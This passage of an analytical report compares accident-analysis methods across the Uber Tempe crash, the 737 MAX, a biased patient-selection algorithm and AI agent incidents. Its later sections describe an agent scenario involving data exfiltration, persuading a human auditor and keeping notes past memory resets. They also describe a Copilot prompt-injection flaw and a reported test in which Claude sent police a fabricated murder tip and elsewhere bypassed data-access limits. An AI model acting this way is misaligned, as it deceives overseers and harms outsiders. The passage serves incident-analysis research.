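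This evidence is weaker than the NTSB's. Much of it comes from journalists' sources inside Uber, and Macrae describes some of the reporting as contested and the framework as provisional. But it suggests that an analyst using any of the three methods could ask what happened to the information from each test drive.

### Missing evidence or a weak method

Some of the blanks in the table are not evidence about the methods. Macrae's only sources for the discarded tracking history and the missing crossing goal are NTSB documents from 2019. Stanton and colleagues could not have included either, whichever method they used.

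Other facts were already public. Macrae's account of the loss of the second operator relies partly on a 2018 press report, and another report from that year said that staff could not ground the fleet if they thought it unsafe. A 2018 outside review commissioned by Uber found that the company had not defined the safety skills that key jobs required. A wider search might have brought these facts into the diagrams before the RAC Foundation published its report in March 2019. The omission of the second operator is notable because other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune.

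The CAST diagram places Uber's supervisors in the control structure at the same level as the police, but the only flaw it records at that level is that the police did not detect and arrest the pedestrian for being under the influence of drugs. It records no flaw for the supervisors because of how the analysts applied CAST. The method requires asking what feedback the supervisors received, which would have led the analysts to the cabin video, if only as an open question.

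The Grayrigg study helps to isolate weaknesses in the methods because both researchers worked from a finished official investigation. Even with full evidence, the AcciMap left out the effect of missing feedback on managers. An analyst can add a box for this, but the basic procedure does not require one. Underwood and Waterson suggest pairing AcciMap with a separate map of information flows. Underwood did the CAST analysis and Waterson did the AcciMap, so although they reviewed each other's work, some of the differences may still come from the analyst.

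### Testing agreement on the Tempe crash

A method is of limited use if its results depend on who applies it. Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different analysts' results agree, and intra-rater reliability measures how closely one analyst's results agree on two occasions. Stanton and colleagues called reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, but admitted that there was little evidence of either for most of the eight methods.

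The most detailed test so far also used the Tempe crash. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and colleagues (2023) compared AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links contributory factors to the tasks people and machines perform. They ran workshops in Queensland, Australia, for people who worked in safety or human factors. Participants learned each method, practised it on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, then spent an hour applying it to the Tempe crash under exam conditions. They repeated the analyses four weeks later. Thirty people provided usable results from both rounds, and the researchers compared the results of ten of the more experienced participants with each other.

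The researchers supplied the contributory factors, so participants did not have to find them. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors on eight levels and then drew the links between the factors. For CAST, they received a finished control structure and 17 factors. They matched each factor to one of 14 control or feedback mechanisms and then classified the type of failure.

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to measure how well people or instruments pick out a signal from noise. The researchers treated one person's answers as a prediction of another's:

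- A hit (H) is an answer that both people gave.
- A false alarm (FA) is an answer that only the first person gave.
- A miss (M) is an answer that only the second person gave.
- A correct rejection (CR) is a possible answer that neither gave.

The hit rate is H / (H + M). A second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, uses all four counts:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

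The correlation is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for answers that match only by chance. Suppose two analysts each assign the same 37 factors to eight levels and agree on 21 of them. That gives 21 hits, 16 false alarms, 16 misses and 243 correct rejections, so the hit rate is 57 per cent and the correlation is 0.51. Hulme and colleagues regard a correlation of 0.8 as strong and set 80 per cent as the minimum acceptable hit rate.

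| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different analysts: hit rate for placing factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Different analysts: hit rate for linking (AcciMap) or classifying factors | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Different analysts: overall correlation | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Same analyst four weeks later: overall correlation | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

No method reached the threshold. Agreement between analysts was highest with CAST. AcciMap was weakest on the links between factors. A typical pair of analysts agreed on where 57 per cent of the factors belonged but on only 27 per cent of the links. Analysts could not reliably reproduce their own links either, and after four weeks only four of the 30 achieved a moderate to high match with those they had drawn before.

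This matters because an AcciMap explains an accident mostly through its arrows. Another analyst with the same boxes might have drawn a different chain of arrows from the published one linking California's permit dispute to Mill Avenue. Hulme and colleagues warn against basing new safety measures on a single analysis for this reason. Their results also complicate the plan to combine AcciMaps from many collisions, because combining unreliable maps would produce more false patterns as well as more genuine ones.

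### How much the experiment proves

CAST's lead is less secure than it looks. Participants were given a ready-made control structure, and drawing one is among the hardest parts of CAST. Hulme and colleagues say that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own. The tasks also differed in difficulty. An AcciMap analyst could link each factor to any of 36 others, while a CAST analyst chose from a short list of failure types. The correlation accounts for chance agreement, but not for how much judgement each task needed.

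The experiment also left out much of what distinguishes CAST. Participants sorted failures into categories of control and feedback but did not work out what each controller believed or why its actions made sense at the time. Two analysts could agree that the operator failed to act and still disagree about what she expected the car to do.

The reported significance levels probably overstate how certain CAST's lead is, because the comparisons between analysts are not independent. The researchers counted 90 comparisons for each method, but ten analysts form only 45 different pairs, and each analyst appears in nine of them.

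Most participants had little experience with the methods. Only eight of the 30 reported medium or high expertise in AcciMap before the training, and only two did so for CAST. Specialists might agree more, and Hulme and colleagues suggest testing whether teams would too. They also propose software that prompts analysts to consider possible links, and mention that large language models might generate some of these links, though they had not tried this.

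Earlier studies found broadly similar results. Hulme and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson, who compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The causal factors overlapped by 65 per cent between the CAST analyses and by 38 per cent between the AcciMaps. Overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent, so the choice of method may affect the findings more than the choice of analyst. In a 2022 health-care study by Igene, Johnson and Long, three teams drew AcciMaps of the same case with 15, 31 and 21 links. The teams agreed less about the organisation than about the people and processes directly involved, which is a problem for AcciMap because analysts use it largely to examine those higher levels.

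Analysts can agree and still be wrong. In 2021 Hulme, Stanton, Salmon, Walker and Waterson compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts. The correlations were weak to moderate for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, again below 0.8. The experts may themselves be wrong, but this is the closest the three methods have come to a test of validity. The team included all three raters who had preferred AcciMap in 2019, so the study is hard to dismiss as the work of hostile critics.

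None of these experiments included FRAM, so they do not show whether FRAM analysts agree. Researchers could test this in much the same way, by giving people a list of functions and asking them to draw the couplings and judge how the outputs vary. But that would not test whether people choose the same functions, and much of a FRAM model depends on that choice.

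## CAST on the Boeing 737 MAX and on a patient-selection algorithm

The Tempe crash is an awkward test of how CAST handles a learned component, because Uber's software combined a recogniser that was very probably learned with rules that engineers wrote. Two other CAST analyses come closer to separating learned components from written rules. One covers the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software consisted of written rules, and the other covers an algorithm that chose patients for extra care using risk scores its developers had fitted to data.

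### The crashes and the software

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes a similar sequence in each accident. A sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The reading set off several alerts and caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly the last few times. The Ethiopian crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft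 was still out of trim. The flight data suggest that they later reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

MCAS stands for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. The NTSB's description of the original version amounts to three rules:

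- If the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passes a threshold, move the stabiliser to push the nose down.
- When the angle falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
- If the pilots use their trim switches, stop. If the angle still reads high five seconds later, push the nose down again.

Under these rules, one false sensor reading was enough to start MCAS, and nothing limited how often it could repeat. Anyone who reads the rules can find these two properties, which were the ones that mattered. But Boeing's engineers could read the rules too, so an analyst still has to explain why the rules looked safe to them.

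### Why the safety assessment missed the danger

*Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), an MIT thesis by Rodrigo Lopes Rose that Leveson supervised, uses CAST to investigate how the industry's assessment methods let through Boeing's false assumptions about pilots. In slides on the work, Rose says most accounts of the crashes identify those assumptions but do not address this question. The thesis therefore examines two standards from the engineering body SAE International, ARP4754 on developing aircraft and ARP4761 on assessing their safety.

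Rose connects the two halves of Leveson's control structure by linking what people believed during design and assessment to what people believed and did in operation. The table below sketches that structure from the NTSB's facts and is not from the thesis.

| Controller | Role in the crashes | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | The nose is too high | One false sensor reading |
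| Pilots | Trimmed the nose back up, but not always fully | Uncertain, with several problems apparently happening at once | Many alerts, none showing which action mattered most |
| Boeing's engineers | Underrated the danger of a false activation | Pilots will recognise the problem and correct it at once | Simulator tests without the other alerts |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Approved assumptions about pilots that proved wrong | Manufacturers may assume an appropriate response | No robust method for checking such assumptions |

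Rose finds four limitations in the standards. The first is that they barely integrate human behaviour into the assessment. Engineers following them assume that crews will keep to documented procedures in foreseeable conditions. They use assumptions about the crew's response to rate how severe a failure would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four categories, because it expected pilots to notice and correct it. According to the Indonesian investigators, whom Rose quotes, this reasoning also made a single sensor seem acceptable. The design therefore depended on pilots responding as Boeing had assumed.

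Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots therefore had no vibrating control column warning them of a stall and no alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, all of which the crews of both accident flights had.

A second limitation is that engineers have no systematic way to find assumptions they don't know they are making. Boeing documented its belief that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one. Rose identifies an undocumented assumption behind this belief, that a false MCAS activation would always look continuous. In fact MCAS moved the stabiliser by a limited amount, stopped when the pilots trimmed against it, and waited five seconds before starting again. The pilots' checklist described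 a runaway as movement that "occurs continuously", so a pilot who knew the checklist well could reasonably have decided that it didn't apply.

The evidence on this point is mixed, because the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same fault and did work it out. After several nose-down movements, they disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it for good. They flew on using manual trim. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but the NTSB does not mention any report of the repeated nose-down movements. If the captain left them out, the next crew did not receive the most useful information the previous crew had.

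The third limitation concerns accidents in which the parts work as intended. A sensor failed in both crashes, but MCAS responded to it as designed. Fault trees handle the sensor failure more easily than MCAS's response, because engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks but cannot assign a meaningful probability to a design mistake. Rose's slides show one tree that includes a false MCAS signal and another that traces a faulty sensor to misleading instruments on the captain's side. In the crashes, one sensor produced both effects at once. The standards include a check for "errors of fact" in requirements, but Rose objects that such checklists give engineers no step-by-step way to challenge what they believe about the system.

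Finally, the standards deal poorly with circular causes. The pilots' trimming stopped MCAS, but the false reading persisted, so MCAS started again and the pilots had to trim once more. The timing and repetition of these actions mattered. Engineers may combine a failure with an operational event, such as the aircraft leaving its normal range of flight, but they must make sure that the two are independent. Rose questions whether they are in this case, since MCAS could itself push the aircraft out of that range.

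### Better requirements and deeper causes

Two software specialists, Daniels and Tudor, argued that MCAS correctly carried out flawed requirements, and that engineers should write better ones in formal languages, which allow software to check them for consistency. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects that this leaves out the human and organisational causes. Rose's findings support the objection. The MCAS rules were consistent with one another, and the mistake was in what people believed about pilots, which checking the rules alone would not have revealed.

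In a lecture given before the accident reports came out, Leveson asked about causes further from the cockpit, including competition from the Airbus A320neo, the FAA's resources, and rule changes that had given Boeing more autonomy. Leveson said this was speculation. Rose's four main findings concern the standards, and rewriting the standards would not relieve commercial pressure or give the FAA more staff.

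Leveson also rejected the argument that the design could not have caused the crashes because other pilots had coped with it. A condition can make harm more likely without producing it every time. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it.

### Changing the aviation standards

As a remedy, Rose proposes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which applies STAMP to hazards before an accident. In STPA, an analyst draws a control structure and asks how each control action could become unsafe, including when nothing has failed. Rose applied it to the systems involved in the two crashes and found that it helped with all four limitations, for instance by helping to test assumptions about how people respond and to judge whether intended behaviour was safe. This shows that STPA can represent the problems. It is weaker evidence that engineers using STPA in advance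 would have found them, because Rose already knew what had gone wrong.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a study for the FAA, provides somewhat better evidence. Experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The organisers then revealed problems that had emerged in service, which neither group had known about. The experts using STPA had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

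More than two-thirds of respondents also thought STPA would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice. That result deserves less weight because it is an opinion about a famous accident, and some of the people asked had missed part of the discussion of it. Thomas is also co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. The exercises were small, and Thomas and Van Houdt say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator. They also report that a manufacturer that tries a new method and finds new hazards has little reason to tell the regulator, because doing so could delay certification.

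Aviation standards have been slow to change. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) reports a vote on a document explaining how to use STPA alongside ARP4754 and ARP4761. Of the 80 committee members who voted for or against it, 48 (60 per cent) approved, short of the 75 per cent required. All 32 opponents proposed wording they would accept, so the disagreement may have been more about the text than the method. In the same month, SAE issued a general standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which covers even processes that consist purely of data.

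### One hundred AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, applied CAST to machine-learning components. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They selected incidents from a subset that researchers had already classified, keeping those in which AI played a meaningful role and someone suffered or narrowly escaped a tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss.

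In 100 of these incidents, Walsh and Schulker found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, mainly from AI in vehicles and other moving machines but also from medical software. The hazard behind them was usually a failure to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mostly because software used in courts, workplaces and social services wrongly imposed penalties or withheld benefits.

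Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and the remedies may be. Their conclusion about losses and hazards follows partly from the method. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains, STPA centres on the loss of things that stakeholders value, and CAST uses the same idea of loss. These things include lives, property and income, so a list of losses at this level would look much the same for almost any technology. Such a list is still useful because it gives safety engineers a familiar place to start.

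The 100 incidents also can't show how common each loss is. The database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it includes only reported incidents. Causes are even harder to study this way. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI incident happened, so their system relies on experts to infer likely causes. For a full CAST analysis, Walsh and Schulker chose an incident that researchers had studied in detail.

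### The patient-selection algorithm and its controllers

Some American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, hoping to prevent emergencies. These programmes are expensive and have limited places. In the case Walsh and Schulker analysed, a machine-learning model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation.

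*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. But because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the model gave Black patients lower scores.

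Walsh and Schulker define the loss as death or injury, the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients, and the safety constraint as a requirement to enrol them. Their control structure has patients at the bottom, the algorithm and doctors above them, and engineers and administrators at the top. The engineers train the algorithm and the administrators approve or reject it. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who make their own decisions.

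| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Chose a poor stand-in for medical need | Limited knowledge of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback from use |
| Administrators | Approved the model | Could not see how it worked; no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future claims, not future needs |
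| Doctors | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | The model enrolled patients automatically; doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias |

The algorithm's entry gives only a technical reason, and the real explanation lies in what the people around it did and didn't know. The engineers knew how the model produced its scores but not enough about why some patients cost less than others. Doctors and administrators knew more about that, but they didn't know how the model worked. Walsh and Schulker treat this as a flaw in communication. A meeting between the two groups could have exposed the problem before anyone used the model, if someone had asked what a low cost meant.

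One of the engineers' reasons is doubtful. Walsh and Schulker write that no better measure of medical need was available, yet they later recommend one, the number of a patient's active chronic conditions. The engineers may have had only claims data, or nobody may have looked for an alternative. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the engineers could say which is right.

Walsh and Schulker's control structure also omits any insurer or regulator and does not show the algorithm's seller as a separate controller. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a commercial product of a kind used across the industry, which a hospital's administrators could refuse to buy but probably could not retrain. A CAST analyst would want to know what the seller told hospitals about the training target and whether any public body checked it. The 737 MAX analysis shows what including those levels can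 add, since it traces Boeing's assumptions to the guidance and standards that permitted them.

### Missing feedback and the four recommendations

None of the three human controllers could see how the algorithm's decisions turned out. Walsh and Schulker suggest monitoring the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. An overall average could hide a racial disparity. In an invented example, enrolled white patients have four conditions on average, enrolled Black patients have five, and Black patients get a fifth of the places. The overall average is 4.2, which looks reasonable for a programme meant for sick people. The averages have to be calculated separately by race to show that Black patients must be sicker to get in. Even separate averages leave out the patients who are harmed, because those patients were not enrolled.

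Engineers could also receive accurate but misleading feedback. If they compared predicted costs with actual costs, a biased model could score well because the comparison left out the gap between cost and need. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness, because they examined the response to a moving stabiliser without the alerts that made the real situation confusing.

Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

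1. Include medical experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
2. Train the model to predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish anonymised results, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how its decisions affect different groups.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors.

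The second has the clearest evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The third would help catch errors that nobody has predicted, including any in the new target, which counts recorded conditions and so misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

For the fourth, the algorithm might recommend patients to a doctor, show the doctor their risk factors, or audit the doctor's own decisions. Walsh and Schulker warn that such arrangements work only if doctors don't share the algorithm's bias. They list this as a finding but give no figures. Doctors were also limited as a safeguard because the algorithm did not refer patients below the 55th percentile, so a doctor might never have reviewed a sick patient who scored below that.

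The recommendations don't include who is responsible for them or how to check whether they have worked, though the fifth part of CAST requires both. They would be hard to assign without knowing whether the hospital or the seller controlled the model.

Components that are not learned can also lack feedback. *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), an MIT report by Thomas, Kim and colleagues, applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that advise doctors. It found that feedback was unused or delayed, and that nobody was clearly in charge of the clinical rules.

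### A written rule and a training target

An analyst can trace the harm from MCAS to particular instructions, and an engineer can change them and predict much of the effect. The trained patient-selection model, like Uber's recogniser, has no such instructions. Its developers set a target and supplied data, and the bias came from a relationship in the data between race, access to care and spending. An analyst would probably learn less from reading the model's internal numbers than from asking who chose the target, who knew how patients came to have low costs, and who could have compared scores with actual illness.

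The two cases differ less than they first appear to, because the algorithm's training target was a decision that people made and wrote down, much like a flawed requirement. "Predict this patient's future costs" is as easy to read as any of the MCAS rules, but the engineers could not tell its effect from reading it, because the effect depended on how the American health system had treated people. Boeing's engineers also misjudged a readable requirement because its effect depended on people outside the software. CAST works well in both cases because it directs the analyst to the beliefs of whoever approved the requirement.

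The patient-selection algorithm is therefore a fairly easy test of CAST on a learned component, because one human choice explains most of the harm and researchers had already identified that choice. Uber's recogniser is a harder test. Its developers presumably trained it to identify objects correctly, which was the right target, so there may be no single decision that explains the changing labels.

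### Harm without an accident

Flight recordings show what happened second by second in the 737 MAX crashes, whereas the harm from the patient-selection algorithm can't be traced to a single moment. Walsh and Schulker list six "events" for the algorithm, but most are ongoing conditions, such as the limited number of places and the use of the scores. The last is the study that revealed the disparity.

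CAST can handle this better than a method that needs a sequence of events. As Appicharla points out, Leveson doesn't require a list of events to start a CAST analysis. The analyst can begin with a loss and the constraint that should have prevented it. Leveson's definition of an accident as an undesired and unplanned "event" that results in a loss still fits this case poorly. Leveson's smoking example fits the patient-selection algorithm even better than it fits the 737 MAX, because some Black patients with complex needs were enrolled and many others were not, so the harm is clear only across the group.

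Others have used CAST on harm that builds up over time. In a 2025 MIT thesis, Braden Brower used it to study conditions that raise the risk of suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington. A control structure shows who could have intervened but is less suited to showing how a problem grows. Brower added a separate model of feedback loops to show how shortages of people and resources reinforced one another.

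Defining the constraint is harder when the harm is a pattern across many patients. A car either meets or violates the constraint "keep the car clear of people". Walsh and Schulker's constraint is that the system must enrol high-risk patients, but with limited places even a perfectly fair model could leave some of them out. Their constraint also doesn't mention race, although the racial disparity revealed the hazard. A better constraint would be that patients with equal needs must have an equal chance of a place. An analyst can test that only by comparing groups, and CAST offers no help in deciding which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable.

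The loss is also less certain for the algorithm than for the 737 MAX. Investigators could name everyone who died in the two crashes. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm passed over sicker patients, and Walsh and Schulker inferred death or injury from that. The inference is reasonable if the programme works, but it doesn't identify who was harmed. An analyst with the medical records could list the patients who would have gained a place under a fairer score. Finding out which of them became ill because they didn't get a place would take a further study of how much the programme helps.

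A hypothetical case might restore some of the missing detail. Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas (2025) applied CAST to a hypothetical helicopter accident, based closely on a real incident, to examine how the FAA granted exemptions from its rules. An analyst could likewise follow an imaginary patient from a missed appointment to a low insurance bill, a low score and an emergency admission. This would make the control loops easier to see, but one patient's case could not show a disparity between groups.

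*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between analysing the causes of a single incident and looking for patterns across many. The patient-selection algorithm needs both kinds of analysis, because it is one entry in the database but the evidence for it consists of many separate decisions. The database's definitions also fit it awkwardly. The classification that Walsh and Schulker used to select their 100 incidents counts a harm as tangible when "a specific entity" suffers it, and a shift in the odds across a population has no obvious specific victim.

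A pattern of this kind also gives nobody a reason to investigate. Each crash led to an official inquiry within days, but a patient who never hears about a care programme has nothing to report. Researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores with patients' health. A hospital that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs could have used the algorithm for years without recording a loss that would prompt a CAST analysis.

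## Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The patient-selection algorithm only scored and sorted patients, whereas an agent can take a wide range of actions in the outside world, which its developers often can't list in advance. Two papers from 2025 address incidents with agents: one looks for hazards before an incident occurs, and the other sets out the records an investigator will need afterwards.

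### A control structure drawn in advance

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considers a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and use the web, and nobody knows whether to trust it. Several controllers oversee it. A weaker, trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work. A human auditor reviews anything suspicious, and the developers responsible for the safeguards can shut down the whole deployment.

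Mylius lists six losses, then concentrates on one of them, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and on one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside. Asking how each control action could become unsafe produces a long list, from which the paper develops four scenarios:

- The developers detect an attempt to send code out but delay the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
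- A bug stops the agent's memory from resetting between tasks, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is safe.
- The agent keeps notes in files it is allowed to edit, so the information outlasts the memory reset.

Tests of the model alone would probably miss the first of these, because it depends on who can overrule whom. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. The evidence is one worked example and, unlike in the FAA exercise, nobody analysed the same agent without STPA for comparison. On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

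CAST uses the same kind of control structure as STPA, so Mylius proposes that a company that has already done an STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly by reusing its diagram and list of unsafe actions. This would save investigators one of the hardest parts of CAST. Mylius's examples of earlier CAST work range from the 737 MAX to the 2008 financial crisis, and none involves an AI agent.

Investigators who reuse a diagram also inherit its boundaries. This one covers an agent in use but not testing before deployment, places the internet outside the system, and counts only the company's own losses. Mylius says that a full analysis could include other people's losses and that a real deployment would need a larger diagram. Both 2026 incidents described below happened during tests and affected outsiders, so investigators would have had to redraw much of the diagram.

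### Records for investigators

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups and link each to the evidence that could confirm it:

| Group | What it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Documentation, records of changes, access to the model |
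| Contextual factors | The wording of the task, the available tools, and the information the agent finds | Users' requests, pages the agent read, errors and settings in its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action | The agent's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

They ask developers to keep complete, time-stamped records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. Developers should also log what changed in each version and record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before, during and after the agent uses it. Incident reports can leave out private material, as long as investigators can ask for it later.

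The public record isn't enough to establish why an AI agent failed, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had distinguished them and followed the hidden instructions anyway. These faults may need different fixes.

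The framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, and its system factors stop at the developer's technical choices. It has no separate group for managers, budgets or regulators. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* goes further and recommends that organisations preserve records of approvals, oversight and how staff escalated concerns. A CAST analyst would want these records as well as those covering the technical factors.

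According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, no near-miss reporting system for AI has been widely adopted, and the memory systems that agents use may not let investigators trace what happened. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Laws also differ on which incidents companies must report. The EU's AI Act requires them to report a "serious incident", which broadly means death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. California's law mostly limits reporting to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. If an agent does something alarming but causes little visible harm, the company may not have to report it under either law.

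### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of those pages was on a police site that collects tips from the public.

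Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The tip's notification email went to spam, and nobody passed the tip to detectives.

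Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude exploited software flaws or bypassed limits on data access. The company judged that all had minimal real-world impact.

The following sketch applies the three methods to the tip. It does not come from a published analysis.

| Part of the incident | AcciMap | CAST | FRAM |
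|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Source of an event: "submits invented tip" | A controller whose unsafe action was submitting the form | A function, "perform a task on the page", with variable output |
| Its instructions | A decision by the test's designers | A control action with a constraint missing | What controls the function |
| The random choice of page | A condition that led to the event | Part of the context | An input that varies from run to run |
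| The spam filtering | Hard to place, because it limited the harm | A broken feedback line to the police | A function that kept the tip from detectives and also hid it |
| The late discovery | A factor in a second outcome, "police learn of the tip late" | Feedback from test logs that arrived late | "Review the logs", with its output too late |

The AcciMap would lead upwards from the instructions to whoever decided to run tests on live websites. It would have to mark their identity and the checks they required as "unknown". The arrow from the instructions to the tip is also uncertain. A ban on submitting forms might well have prevented the tip, but Fortune mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), similarly says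 that clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have avoided some of the failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and automated checks.

CAST would have the analyst examine the language model's process model, which is much harder to reconstruct than that of Uber's software. The car's log listed a label and a predicted path for each object. A language model produces no such list, so the analyst has to infer its process model from the text it received and produced. The tip doesn't show whether the model had treated the page as an exercise or as a working police form. Telling the model that the site was real might have helped in the first case but would not have in the second. The designers have a process model too. They may have assumed that "anything destructive" covered a false statement to the police, and only they could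 confirm that.

The test probably worked partly because the model invented plausible text, since an agent that has to make up a task for a web form also has to make up text to enter in it. On a practice form, the same output would have counted as a success. A FRAM analyst would therefore also ask how many forms the model had submitted on other runs, and how many of those reached a person who might act on them. The analyst could treat a log of such submissions as a record of near misses.

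### Eighty-one days

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" without separating the time taken to detect the tip from the time taken to report it, which have different causes and remedies.

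An AcciMap that ended with the submission of the tip would leave out the delay, which came afterwards. To include it, the analyst would have to add the second outcome shown in the table. CAST handles the delay more naturally, as missing feedback. Anthropic had the evidence from the first day, but a log provides feedback only when a person or program examines it and raises an alarm.

The size of the logs makes this difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases, describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read and did. The search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, including one from January that staff identified only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review,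 and Claude found no further cases as serious.

Such searches would be useless if logs were deleted too soon. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under that policy, the record could have been deleted well before the 72 days were up.

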